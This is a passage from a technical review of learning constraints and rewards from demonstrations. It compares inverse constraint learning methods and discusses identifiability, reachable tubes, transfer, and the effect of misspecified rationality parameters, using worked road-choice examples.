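On Swimmer, reducing the entropy weight from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the violation rate from almost nothing to a third of all time steps. Baert and colleagues recommend tuning the weight for each task, but the violation rates in the table couldn't guide tuning on a real problem, because they depend on the true constraint, which the observer wouldn't know. The evidence for pre-training is weaker than Baert and colleagues suggest. Rewards are lower without it on all five tasks, but the difference is more than twice its standard error only on Walker.

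On the motorway tasks, their method beat the others by a wide margin under both the distance constraint and the speed limit. It still broke the speed limit on at least roughly 8 per cent of time steps. Even an expert trained on the true constraint can't avoid some violations, because some recorded cars already violate the constraint at the start of a run.

Baert and colleagues also repeated the transfer test from Ant to Point and to the Ant with two disabled legs. Agents that used Baert and colleagues' learned cost did slightly better than those that used Anwar and colleagues' constraint, and much better, in both reward and violations, than those that used a cost from the variational or adversarial method.

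### Does causal entropy explain the gains?

Baert and colleagues' method gets better results than Anwar and colleagues', but the gains can't be credited to causal entropy alone. The two methods also differ in the form of the cost, the update rule and the pre-training, and any of these could explain the gains. Baert and colleagues' ablations vary the weight on the entropy and remove the pre-training, but none replaces causal entropy with the entropy of whole trajectories while keeping everything else the same.

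The robot tasks are deterministic, so maximising either entropy gives the same policy. Something other than the choice of entropy must have made the method better on Half-Cheetah and Walker. It could also have contributed to the motorway results, which Baert and colleagues attribute to the high randomness of traffic.

The grid is the best evidence for their explanation, because the gap widened as randomness increased. But the entropy weight there was only 0.00001. An agent with four possible moves that chose completely at random would get an entropy bonus of 0.000014 points per step, compared with a penalty of 1 point per step. At this weight, adding the entropy of the outcomes to the objective would hardly change the policy.

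The baseline is also less "non-causal" than its name suggests. Anwar and colleagues derive their likelihood from the trajectory model, but they train the policy in a simulator, where transitions follow their true probabilities. The policy therefore can't control random outcomes, unlike the driver who could choose clear weather on the mountain pass. A direct test would be easy on the grid, where the transition probabilities are known. One could run the same algorithm with each type of entropy, at several weights, and compare the learned costs with the true forbidden cells.

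### Penalties as the target

Some methods learn a penalty instead of a ban. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) studies trade-offs such as breaking a speed limit in an emergency. Its method, MESC-IRL, keeps the known reward and learns penalties on states, actions and features that explain the difference between the expert's behaviour and what that reward alone would predict. Scobee and Sastry's search can't represent these trade-offs, because a single violation in the records rules the constraint out. A model with penalties can account for a few violations by learning a smaller penalty.

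Glazier and colleagues intend the method for non-deterministic problems, but Baert and colleagues list it among the methods that use ordinary entropy, which they consider unsuitable for random dynamics. If that is right, its penalties can compensate for the trajectory model's errors about risk. In the mountain pass example, it takes a penalty of 4.3 on the pass to lower the trajectory model's prediction from 78.7 per cent of trips to the causal model's 4.7 per cent, although nothing about the pass is forbidden or discouraged.

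In summer, when the pass is always clear, a driver with no penalty would take it on 88 per cent of trips, but an agent with the false learned penalty would take it on only 9 per cent. The right model of randomness therefore matters at least as much for soft constraints as for hard ones, because a penalty can take any size and so can hide an error of any size.

### Imitation without a cost function

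An agent that only has to repeat the expert's task may not need a cost function. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, propose SCOPIL, which maximises reward and entropy but limits how far the policy may diverge from the expert's. It measures the divergence by how improbable the expert's recorded actions are under the policy. A multiplier raises the weight on imitation while the divergence exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

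SCOPIL was tested in a game where the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The marble had to stay above a line and out of a circle, and the agent learned from 40 demonstrated games. It broke these rules 0.087 times per game on average, compared with 1.54 times for Anwar and colleagues' method and 1.99 for an agent trained on reward alone. It needed an eighth as many training steps as Anwar and colleagues' method. Its reward was somewhat lower, at $-13.5$ compared with $-11.9$ and $-11.3$ for the other two.

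Many demonstrations went round the circle on one side and many on the other. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute the poor result of Anwar and colleagues' method to this split, because its agent tended to steer between the two routes and through the circle. On a harder board with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL's violations rose to 1.71 per game.

These are good results for imitation, although the test games began from the same positions as the demonstrations. However, SCOPIL never identifies what is forbidden. If the hole moved to the other side of the board, the expert's actions would be a poor guide, and the agent would have no separate record of the line and the circle to use instead.

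### Is a learned cost only a corrected reward?

Baert and colleagues train each policy on the reward $R - \lambda \cdot \phi$, so one can also describe their method as inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is true of learned constraints in general. They start from Kim and colleagues' description of ICRL as a game between a cost function $c$, a multiplier $\lambda$ and a policy $\pi$:

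$$\max_c\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_\pi\; J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under $\pi$. Only the product $\lambda c$ appears. A cost of 0.5 with a multiplier of 4 has exactly the same effect as a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 1. If the cost function can take any positive scale, the multiplier is redundant, and three nested problems become two.

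The condition on scale excludes networks whose output always lies between 0 and 1, such as Anwar and colleagues'. Baert and colleagues' cost satisfies the condition because its multipliers can grow without limit, and their algorithm already has only two levels. Dropping the multiplier has a theoretical drawback, since an unbounded set of costs violates an assumption behind Kim and colleagues' performance guarantees. Hugessen and colleagues reply that these guarantees often do not apply to deep networks.

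They tested the simpler method on the five robot tasks, with five seeds and 5 million training steps per run. The basic version clips the costs to a fixed positive range. An improved version replaces the clipping with a term that pulls the cost of the expert's steps towards zero. It also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets part of the policy and of the cost estimator so they can adapt as the cost changes.

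Hugessen and colleagues summarised the results with four statistics, including the mean and median across tasks. The improved version earned significantly more feasible reward than Anwar and colleagues' method on all four, and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Even the basic version had a lower violation rate than Anwar and colleagues' method on three. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the term that pulls the expert's costs towards zero. The separate networks and the resets helped slightly together, but neither helped alone.

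In another test, 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the Half-Cheetah demonstrations contained violations. Both methods kept their own violation rates near zero. The simpler one earned more reward on average, though the difference was significant only when 20 per cent of the demonstrations contained violations. Earlier results, by contrast, had suggested that the extra multiplier makes a method more robust to such data.

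This evidence undermines Baert and colleagues' claim, based on their adversarial baseline, that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for learning constraints. It doesn't show that the simpler method is better in general. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with SAC, while the baselines used PPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. When they tried to rebuild Anwar and colleagues' method with SAC, it performed poorly, so they couldn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the multiplier. Results also varied widely between seeds.

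### What carries over to a new task

The robot comparison measures performance on the tasks where the agents learned the costs. Yue and colleagues instead study which rewards and costs are consistent with an expert's behaviour, and what happens when those rewards and costs are used in a new environment. For each approach, they define the set of all functions that make the expert's policy optimal, then compare the sets.

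In the three-road example, suppose a perfectly rational expert always takes the middle road, and there is no correction or cost on that road. Any reward correction that makes her choice optimal is acceptable. The short road's correction must be $-1$ or lower, but the long road's can be anything up to $+1$. The long road could therefore have a correction of $-5$, although she had no reason to take it even without one.

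A cost function must meet stricter conditions. An action that would earn more than the expert's choice must have a higher cost, or the expert would have taken it. An action the expert didn't take that would earn no more than the chosen one must not have a higher cost. So the short road gets a positive cost and the long road gets none. This definition builds in the preference for few constraints that earlier methods tried to add with a penalty or a prior.

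It also explains why the method needs more data. To apply the conditions, an observer must estimate which unused actions would have earned more. The upper bound on the number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest non-zero difference in value between an action and the expert's policy. If that difference shrinks from 20 km to 200 m, the bound becomes about 10,000 times larger. Yue and colleagues derive their bounds for an observer who samples every state and action equally often. The bounds for the two approaches concern the accuracy of different things, a cost and a correction to the reward, so equal accuracy doesn't mean quite the same thing for both.

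Hugessen and colleagues claim that the simpler method transfers no worse. This need not contradict Yue and colleagues' proof that a reward correction can fail in a new environment, because the two groups reuse what the agent learned in different ways. Yue and colleagues add the same fixed correction to the new reward, while Hugessen and colleagues treat the learned function as a constraint and fit a new multiplier for the new task. Yue and colleagues also report that experiments in several environments support their theory.

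A new multiplier can correct the size of a learned penalty, but not its location. If the agent learned a penalty of 1.5 on the short road and that road now saves 10 km, the multiplier can rise until the agent stops using it. But suppose the agent also learned a penalty of 5 on the long road, which fits the demonstrations equally well. Treated as a hard constraint, this cost function bans both roads. If the middle road doesn't lead to the new destination, the agent has no permitted route, although the long road was never closed. The term that pulls the expert's costs towards zero can't prevent this, because the expert never used the long road.

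Baert and colleagues transferred the cost learned in Ant to new agents, which they trained with an algorithm that fits its own multiplier. This is a small example of the reuse that Hugessen and colleagues have in mind. The good results show that a cost learned as a reward correction can work as a constraint elsewhere, at least for a single threshold on position.

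## Which constraints behaviour can identify

An expert may avoid a state because it is forbidden, because it offers too little reward, or because it leads unavoidably to a forbidden state. In all three cases, the state never appears in the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same task can sometimes show which explanation is correct, but in some cases no number of them is enough.

### Three reasons to avoid a road

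Suppose a driver never uses a road. If the road is closed and would otherwise have been attractive, evidence of the closure builds up quickly. If an unconstrained driver would use the road on half her trips, five trips without it are 32 times as likely when the road is closed as when it is open. The observer still can't tell a legal ban from a physical barrier or a very large penalty.

If a road offers a low reward, its absence from the records is very weak evidence that it is closed, because drivers would rarely take it even if it were open. At $\beta = 1$ per kilometre, a driver would take a road 10 km longer than the alternative on only 0.0045 per cent of trips. It would take about 66,000 trips without it to make a closure 20 times as likely as an open road. This assumes that the observer has the right reward. If the short road has a toll that the observer doesn't know about, the model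 wrongly predicts traffic there, and the toll looks like a closure.

In the third case, an open one-way road leads only to a closed bridge. As with the dead ends in the greedy search, closing the road as well as the bridge eliminates no further trips. More generally, let $F$ be the set of forbidden states, and let $T(F)$ contain $F$ and every state from which a trip must eventually enter $F$. A trip enters $T(F)$ exactly when it enters $F$, so in a deterministic MDP

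$$m(T(F)) = m(F), \qquad Z(T(F)) = Z(F).$$

The two sets have the same likelihood for every possible set of demonstrations, and so does any set between them. If the road is the only way to reach the bridge, the road might even be closed and the bridge open. No number of trips across town can distinguish these possibilities, whereas 66,000 trips would be enough with a low-reward road.

### Failure sets and reachable tubes

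Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning generally recovers the larger set. In their control engineering terms, $F$ is the failure set and $T(F)$ is its backward reachable tube. A car travelling fast towards a tree one metre away has not yet failed, but it is already in the tube. Their definition also allows for disturbances such as wind, so a state is in the tube if the worst possible disturbance can push the car into the failure set whatever the driver does.

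The argument has two steps. The first compares two experts who maximise the same objective, one avoiding the failure set and the other avoiding the whole tube. Entering the tube means failing later, so the first expert never enters it. The tube contains the failure set, so the second expert never fails. Both therefore have the same optimal policies.

The second step shows what a classifier learns from such an expert. The learner begins with no constraint and maximises reward plus causal entropy, and the entropy term makes it visit every state at least occasionally. The expert maximises the same objective under the constraint, and so visits every state outside the tube but none inside. If $\rho(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, the best classifier between the two gives each state the score

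$$c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

This score is infinite inside the tube and finite outside it, so one round of exact learning recovers the tube.

This result requires entropy. A perfect optimiser would follow only the best routes, so the score would be infinite on every other state the learner visited. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to achieve in practice, but point out that demonstrations from many tasks can provide it. The first step also needs a stronger assumption about disturbances than they state. If the wind is usually mild, a driver may pass safely through part of the tube, so the learned set will leave that part out.

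Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated car that must avoid a circular obstacle. By default, the car drives forwards at a speed of 0.6. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5, so it can reverse at 0.9. A less agile version can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can reverse at only 0.1, and wind of up to 0.6 along each axis can blow it into an obstacle just ahead. They computed each car's tube numerically on a grid of 8 million cells, then learned a constraint for each car with Kim and colleagues' method, using about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals.

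The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers believed they were recovering the failure set because they usually tested agile systems.

The evidence for the match is mostly visual. The paper also reports accuracy, precision and recall over three random seeds, but according to the caption, these scores compare the learned set with the true obstacle. If the caption is correct, they don't measure how well the method recovers the tube.

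### Transfer to agents with other dynamics

The failure set stays the same when a different vehicle drives through the same environment, but the tube changes. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, and a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. Both must avoid the same wall, but the lorry's tube extends twice as far from it.

A constraint learned from lorry drivers is too strict for the car, which would have to keep 50 m from the wall at a speed where 25 m is enough. In a narrow street this could leave the car with no permitted route. A constraint learned from a very agile vehicle doesn't have this problem, because that vehicle's tube is almost identical to the failure set.

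Qadri and colleagues also conclude that a constraint from a moderately agile system is too strict for a less agile one, but their own definitions imply that it causes no extra caution. They reason that the less agile system will treat the other system's tube as the failure set and then avoid a further tube around it. However, a lorry that starts braking 50 m from the wall never enters the car's tube. When the lorry has slowed to 10 m/s, it has 12.5 m left, and the car's tube at that speed is only 6.25 m deep. In general, a vehicle outside its own tube can always stay outside it, and that tube contains the whole tube of any more agile vehicle.

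The lorry, which is less agile, still needs to plan ahead. If it used the car's constraint as a signal to start braking, it would start 25 m from the wall and hit it at 14 m/s.

To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. When the tubes are nested, as in the braking example, the result is the tube of the most agile system, and demonstrations from slower systems don't change it. They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics. A constraint on position alone would shrink to the wall, provided some demonstrations stop close to it.

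For some purposes the tube is more useful than the failure set. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use a learned constraint to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions as little as possible while keeping the system safe. A filter given only the position of a tree would intervene too late to avoid it. In four simulated tasks, their filter performed about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. They warn that if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the learned constraint will also forbid safe states.

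### What limits hide about rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the mirror image of constraint inference, in which the observer knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. They consider soft constraints, each limiting the average of a cost $\Psi_i(s,a)$. With an entropy weight of $1/\beta$, they show that the expert's policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $r$ exactly when

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + \Big[\eta(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\eta(s')\Big] + \sum_i \xi_i \Psi_i(s,a)$$

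for some function $\eta$ and some numbers $\xi_i \ge 0$, where the sum covers only the limits that the expert just meets.

The observer can measure the first term directly from behaviour. The bracketed term, called potential shaping, never affects the expert's choices because its contributions cancel along a trajectory and leave only $\eta(s_0)$. The last term appears because behaviour under a limit doesn't show how much more of something the expert would have liked.

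Their example has a single decision between two options, such as two roads. The second road is worth 2 units more than the first, but the driver may use it on at most 75 per cent of trips. With $\beta = 1$, she would use it on 88 per cent of trips if there were no limit, and uses it on exactly 75 per cent with the limit. Without a limit, taking the second road three times as often as the first would imply a reward difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. An observer who knows about the limit can therefore conclude only that the true difference is at least 1.10. An observer who ignores it will infer a difference of exactly 1.10, and will wrongly predict that she keeps using the second road on 75 per cent of trips after the limit is lifted.

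An observer who knows that the true difference is 2 can use the same equation to calculate that $\xi = 2 - 1.10 = 0.90$. But a permanent penalty of 0.90 on the second road would produce the same behaviour as the limit, so the observer cannot tell from this behaviour which one applies. A new task could distinguish them. If the second road became worth 4 units more than the first, a driver under the limit would still use it 75 per cent of the time, but a driver facing the penalty would use it 96 per cent of the time.

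Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a penalty exists whenever the regularisation, the term that spreads out the expert's choices, is strictly convex, as entropy regularisation is. This qualifies Lindner and colleagues' argument that a penalty sometimes can't replace a soft constraint. With entropy regularisation, a penalty can reproduce a driver's split between two roads without making the roads exactly equal in value. However, a task with different rewards generally needs a different penalty.

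Entropy also ensures that the expert takes every action some of the time. Without it, the equation gains another term, because lowering the reward of an unused action by any amount would not change the expert's choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with the same two options, no limit, and a squared penalty in place of entropy. The expert then always picks the second option, so its behaviour gives no lower bound on the reward of the first.

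Entropy therefore lets constraint inference distinguish a forbidden action from an unattractive one. Under the entropy model, every allowed action eventually appears in the records, however bad it is, whereas under the squared penalty some may never appear. Even with unlimited data, then, telling the two apart depends on the assumed form of the expert's mistakes.

A learned reward carries over to all slightly different dynamics and all limits only if the observer identifies it up to a constant. Restricting the possible rewards can make this achievable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the reward is a combination of known features. If no non-zero combination of these features could also be made from shaping terms and safety costs, the observer can identify the reward exactly. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition by comparing the ranks of three matrices:

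$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi, \Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\Xi,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the features and those of $\Xi$ are the shaping directions and safety costs.

They tested the condition on a grid of 36 cells with limits on two regions. Features for the 20 boundary cells satisfied the condition, but features for all 36 cells did not. The table shows how much lower the expert's objective was when an agent used the learned reward instead of the true one after the limits were lifted.

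| Features | Observer knows the limits | Observer ignores the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 boundary cells | less than $10^{-12}$ | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | 0.0017 | 0.59 |

The learning algorithm received the expert's exact visiting frequencies, so a shortage of data did not cause these losses. Leaving out the limits did far more harm than using too many features.

### Demonstrations from several tasks

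Observing a different task can resolve ambiguities that more observations of the same task can't. Suppose the driver in the earlier example now has a destination for which the road that was 10 km longer is 10 km shorter. If she uses it, the road is open. If she still avoids it, that single trip gives 10 nats of evidence for a closure, more than three times as much as the earlier 66,000 trips combined.

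Kim and colleagues developed this idea into a method for learning one constraint from many tasks. With a single task, the method can overfit as pure likelihood maximisation does, by forbidding everything the expert didn't visit. With several tasks, the constraint must allow all the experts' behaviour, so each new task can show that more of the environment is allowed.

Recovering the exact cost of every state-action pair would take many tasks. Kim and colleagues give a condition that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must reach the cost limit and have a reason to exceed it, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. On Scobee and Sastry's grid of 81 states and 8 actions, this would mean 648 policies. These policies would still leave the costs undetermined by a constant, because the proof uses only the differences between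 how often the experts visit each pair. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves these differences unchanged, so one also needs to know the cost limit to fix the constant.

Kim and colleagues argue that exact recovery is usually unnecessary, because a robot needs the constraint to be right only where its tasks might take it. They prove that if new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, the learned constraint will produce policies that are, on average, nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts'. The number of demonstrated tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. At 95 per cent confidence, going from a thousand candidates to a million requires about 70 per cent more tasks.

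They tested this in a maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. The experts performed ten tasks, each from a starting position on the left to a cell in the rightmost column. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right walls.

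The separate networks probably fail because of how their outputs are combined. If only one task uses a corridor, the other nine networks may all mark it as forbidden, and both the average and the maximum will then forbid it too. One safe visit should be enough to show that a corridor is allowed, which suggests taking the minimum instead.

Whether a constraint can be recovered also depends on the form it is allowed to take. In single-task tests, Kim and colleagues accurately recovered a speed limit and a boundary line by allowing only linear functions of a robot's velocity or position. When they added noise to the experts' actions, they no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy got more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

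### Choosing among the remaining constraints

Behaviour in several tasks may still be consistent with more than one constraint set. An observer can then restrict the list of candidates, penalise larger sets, or use a prior to calculate the probability of each set. These choices differ when, for example, the records make it almost certain that at least one of the two routes, the one-way road and the bridge, is closed but can't show which.

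If the list contains only bridges, the search will choose the bridge. This is sensible if the observer knows that the city closes only bridges, but the search will never find a closed road. A restricted list works best when the observer knows the form of the constraint in advance, as in the tests with linear functions.

A penalty on size rules out closing both bridges, because closing either one alone explains the records equally well, but it can't determine which one is closed. The penalty also depends on how the map is divided into cells. If each forbidden cell adds 2.94 nats, closing a bridge adds 2.94 nats on a coarse map where the bridge is one cell and 29.4 nats on a map that divides it into ten.

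A prior can make use of other information. Suppose that 5 per cent of bridges and 1 per cent of roads are closed at any time, independently. Given that at least one of the two is closed, the probability is 84 per cent for the bridge and 17 per cent for the road. These add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because both may be closed. The prior alone determines the split, and further trips across town will not change it. A single best set would show the road as open, but the posterior shows the uncertainty, so a planner can decide whether a 17 per cent risk is acceptable.

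A full posterior over sets contains more information than a separate probability for each state. Treating the two closures as independent, with probabilities of 84 and 17 per cent, would give a 13 per cent chance that both the road and the bridge are open, which the records rule out. Liu and colleagues' variational method has this limitation because it gives each state-action pair its own Beta distribution.

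There are usually too many sets of closures to list, but an observer can sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts with any set and proposes opening or closing one road at random. It accepts the change if the new set is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. In the long run, the share of steps in which a road is closed estimates the probability that it is closed. In the MaxEnt model, the sampler must recalculate $Z(C)$ for each proposal, so sampling is slower than a greedy search.

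Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) applied Bayesian inference to constraints in finite problems with random outcomes. Liu and colleagues' survey lists their method among those for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. A posterior is most useful in this setting because it can distinguish states that the evidence shows to be forbidden from states that the demonstrations never tested.

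*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) presents a method that learns constraints from people's preferences between groups of demonstrations. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of preferring A to B as $e^{R(A)}/(e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)})$, the same formula as a MaxEnt choice between two roads. The extension lets some preferences have a larger margin than others, which indicates how serious each violation is. In the paper's experiments, the method inferred constraints more accurately and efficiently than earlier constraint-learning and Bayesian preference-learning methods. If one of the groups breaks a rule, a preference can provide direct evidence of what is forbidden, which safe demonstrations alone never do.

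### Asking for informative demonstrations

An observer who can request demonstrations can choose tasks that distinguish between the remaining candidate constraints. In the example of the road and the bridge, the observer could ask for a trip to a house on the one-way road. The driver can get there only if the road is open, so one such trip would show which candidate is right, while thousands of trips across town would not.

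Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice for continuous motion. They assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve it, rather than using the MaxEnt model. Where the expert's path presses against a forbidden region, the conditions for a constrained optimum give a point on the region's edge and the direction the edge faces there.

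The method fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these points and directions. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It draws several possible constraint functions from the distribution.
2. On the edge of each one, it finds the point where the distribution is most uncertain.
3. It chooses a start and a goal so that the expert's path is likely to touch the true edge near that point.
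4. It asks for a demonstration between them and fits the distribution again.

The choice of start and goal depends on the shape of the forbidden region. If the region bulges outwards, the method places them on either side of the bulge, so that a straight line between them would cut through it and the expert has to go around. If the region curves inwards, the method searches perpendicular to the edge. The shape isn't known in advance, so the method tries both.

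Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle and quadcopter, and on a real seven-joint robot arm. It recovered the constraints more accurately than a baseline that chose tasks at random. They cite Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown's method as earlier work on active constraint learning, but describe their own as the first to work in continuous state spaces. The method depends on the expert going right up to the constraint, so if a driver kept a wide safety margin, it would infer a boundary where there is none.

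### When the reward is also unknown

Without a known reward, an observer can't tell which options the expert had a reason to take. If a driver always takes a 3 km road instead of a 2 km one, and the observer knows she wants a short trip, the 2 km road is probably closed. If the observer doesn't know what she wants, she may just prefer the 3 km road, and the observer can be certain only that the 3 km road is allowed.

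Lindner and colleagues build a guarantee from this weaker evidence. They assume that several safe experts share the same soft constraints but may have different rewards. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the average features of two experts' behaviour, and suppose that the unknown cost is a weighted sum of those features, with weights $\theta$ and a budget $\epsilon$. If both experts keep within the budget, then so does any mixture of the two:

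$$\theta \cdot f_A \le \epsilon, \quad \theta \cdot f_B \le \epsilon \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \theta \cdot \big(w f_A + (1-w) f_B\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for } 0 \le w \le 1.$$

This holds for any weights and any number of constraints, so the observer doesn't need to know them. Suppose one safe driver averages 4 minutes in bus lanes and no close overtakes per trip, and another averages no time in bus lanes and 2 close overtakes. A policy that averages 2 minutes and 1 overtake must also be safe. The two drivers don't need to have been good at reaching their goals.

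The guarantee makes the method cautious. A driver who averages 1 minute and 0.2 overtakes is not a mixture of the two experts, so the method would not certify her behaviour, although she does less of both. An observer who learned that neither feature can ever make driving safer could include her. If every road is a separate feature, the method also excludes any road that no expert used. Unrestricted maximum likelihood would close the same roads, but here the exclusion is a deliberate safety margin.

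Kim and colleagues object that the method makes an agent replay the experts' behaviour, so the agent may perform very badly on a new task. This objection is strong when the features describe every state and action separately, but weaker when there are only a few features, because a new policy can then match the experts' average feature values while taking routes that none of them used.

More varied demonstrations reduce the problem. Optimal experts tend to operate at the boundary of the safe set, and experts with different rewards reach different parts of it. Lindner and colleagues prove that with nearly optimal demonstrations, their estimate converges to the true safe set and the resulting policy loses no reward. In grid environments and a driving simulation with several constraints, their method learned safe behaviour that also transferred to new tasks and environments. Alternatives based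 on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

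## Assumptions about rationality and noise

A driver's recorded route can differ from the best permitted route for reasons unrelated to constraints. She may carelessly choose a longer road, a skid may carry her somewhere she didn't mean to go, or a GPS error may place her on a road she never used. An observer whose model omits any of these errors may mistake noise for a constraint or miss a real constraint.

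| Noise | Example | Part of the model | Methods that represent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In choices | Taking the 3 km road when the 2 km road is open | Rationality parameter β | All MaxEnt and causal entropy models |
| In outcomes | Skidding into a ditch | Transition probabilities | Causal entropy models |
| In the record | A GPS error or a rare violation | Probability that a run ignores the constraint | Models with penalties, in part |

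β covers only errors among permitted actions. If a driver turns into a closed road by mistake, no value of β can explain it, because a hard constraint gives that turn a probability of zero however careless she is. The observer has to allow for such violations separately.

### The effect of a wrong β

In the three-road example, every recorded trip takes the second road. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood per trip from closing the first road and then the third, for three assumed values of β. The middle row repeats the earlier result.

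| Assumed β (per km) | Closing the first road (nats) | Then closing the third (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.458 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 1.094 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.049 |

At $\beta = 3$, a driver would take an open 2 km road on 95 per cent of trips, so if she never uses it, that is strong evidence that it is closed. She would rarely take the 4 km road even if it were open, so her not using it is only weak evidence of a closure. At $\beta = 0.1$, she hardly cares about distance. An observer who assumes this value expects her to use every open road regularly, and so concludes that every unused road is forbidden.

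If the driver's true β is 3 and only the first road is closed, she uses the third road on 4.7 per cent of trips, and the chance that she never uses it in ten trips is about 60 per cent. An observer who assumes a β of 0.1 expects her to use the third road on 47.5 per cent of trips if it is open. The observer therefore finds ten trips without it about 630 times more likely if it is closed than if it is open.

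Overestimating the expert's rationality instead leads the observer to mistake attractive open options for closed ones. If the true β is 0.1 and all three roads are open, there is a 10 per cent chance that the expert avoids the first road on all five trips. An observer who assumes a β of 3 calculates this chance as 3 in 10 million, so after seeing five such trips, the observer concludes that the road is almost certainly closed.

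More records eventually correct these mistakes when the constraints are hard, because a single trip on a road shows that it is open, but they do not correct the same mistakes in learned penalties. Suppose that all three roads are open, the true β is 1, and thousands of trips divide between the roads in the expected shares of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. An observer who assumes a β of 3 can match these shares only by adding penalties, such as 1.33 on the first road and 0.67 on the second. An observer who assumes a β of 0.5 needs penalties of 1 on the second road and 2 on the third. More trips would only make either observer more confident in these false penalties.

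### Setting β in practice

Constraint inference methods usually fix $\beta$ in advance, often implicitly. The likelihood in Liu and colleagues' benchmark contains the exponential of the raw reward, which amounts to setting $\beta = 1$ in the task's reward units. On Half-Cheetah, where a good run earns about 3,800 points, this would make a run with 1 per cent less reward about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ times as likely as the good run. The formula therefore unintentionally describes an almost perfect optimiser.

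Policy training then uses a separate weight on entropy, so one method can contain two different values of β.

A better approach is to estimate β from behaviour recorded when no unknown constraint applied. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to β is

$$\sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \big(R(\xi) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[R]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\beta[R]$ is the average reward that the model predicts. The best β is therefore the one at which the predicted average equals the recorded one. As before, an average of 2.425 km on the three open roads gives a β of 1.

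The same calculation fails if the records already reflect a constraint. Suppose the first road closes and the driver's β stays at 1. Her trips now average 3.27 km, longer than the 3 km she would average by choosing among three open roads at random. An observer who doesn't know about the closure would estimate a β of 0 and attribute the whole detour to carelessness.

Estimating β and the constraints together creates a different ambiguity. If all trips take the second road, closing only the first road gives them a probability that approaches one as β goes to infinity, while closing both unused roads gives them a probability of one at any β. Without a prior on β or other evidence about it, the observer can't tell from the records whether a very careful driver faced one closed road or an ordinary driver faced two.

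An observer who is unsure of β can repeat the inference at several values. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 nats per trip, the search closes the first road at every β, but it closes the third only if β is below 2.25. The third road's closure is less reliable because it depends on the value of β, which nobody has measured.

### Why reward learning tolerates some errors

A wrong β does less damage in reward learning. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far the expert's real behaviour can differ from the observer's model without invalidating the inferred reward. The analysis covers the standard models of behaviour, including causal entropy and the Boltzmann model, where an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its value.

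Let $f$ be the observer's model, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the rule that the expert really follows. The main condition in the definition of robustness, as *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* states it, is

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R_1 \equiv R_2.$$

Here $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is the reward the observer infers from the resulting behaviour. The symbol $\equiv$ means the two rewards are equivalent for the observer's purpose, for instance because they rank all policies in the same order.

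This test doesn't detect a wrong β, because the scale of the learned reward changes to compensate. This is also true for causal entropy, because maximising $R + H/\beta$ gives the same policy as maximising $\beta R + H$. Constraint inference can't compensate in this way, because its reward is fixed.

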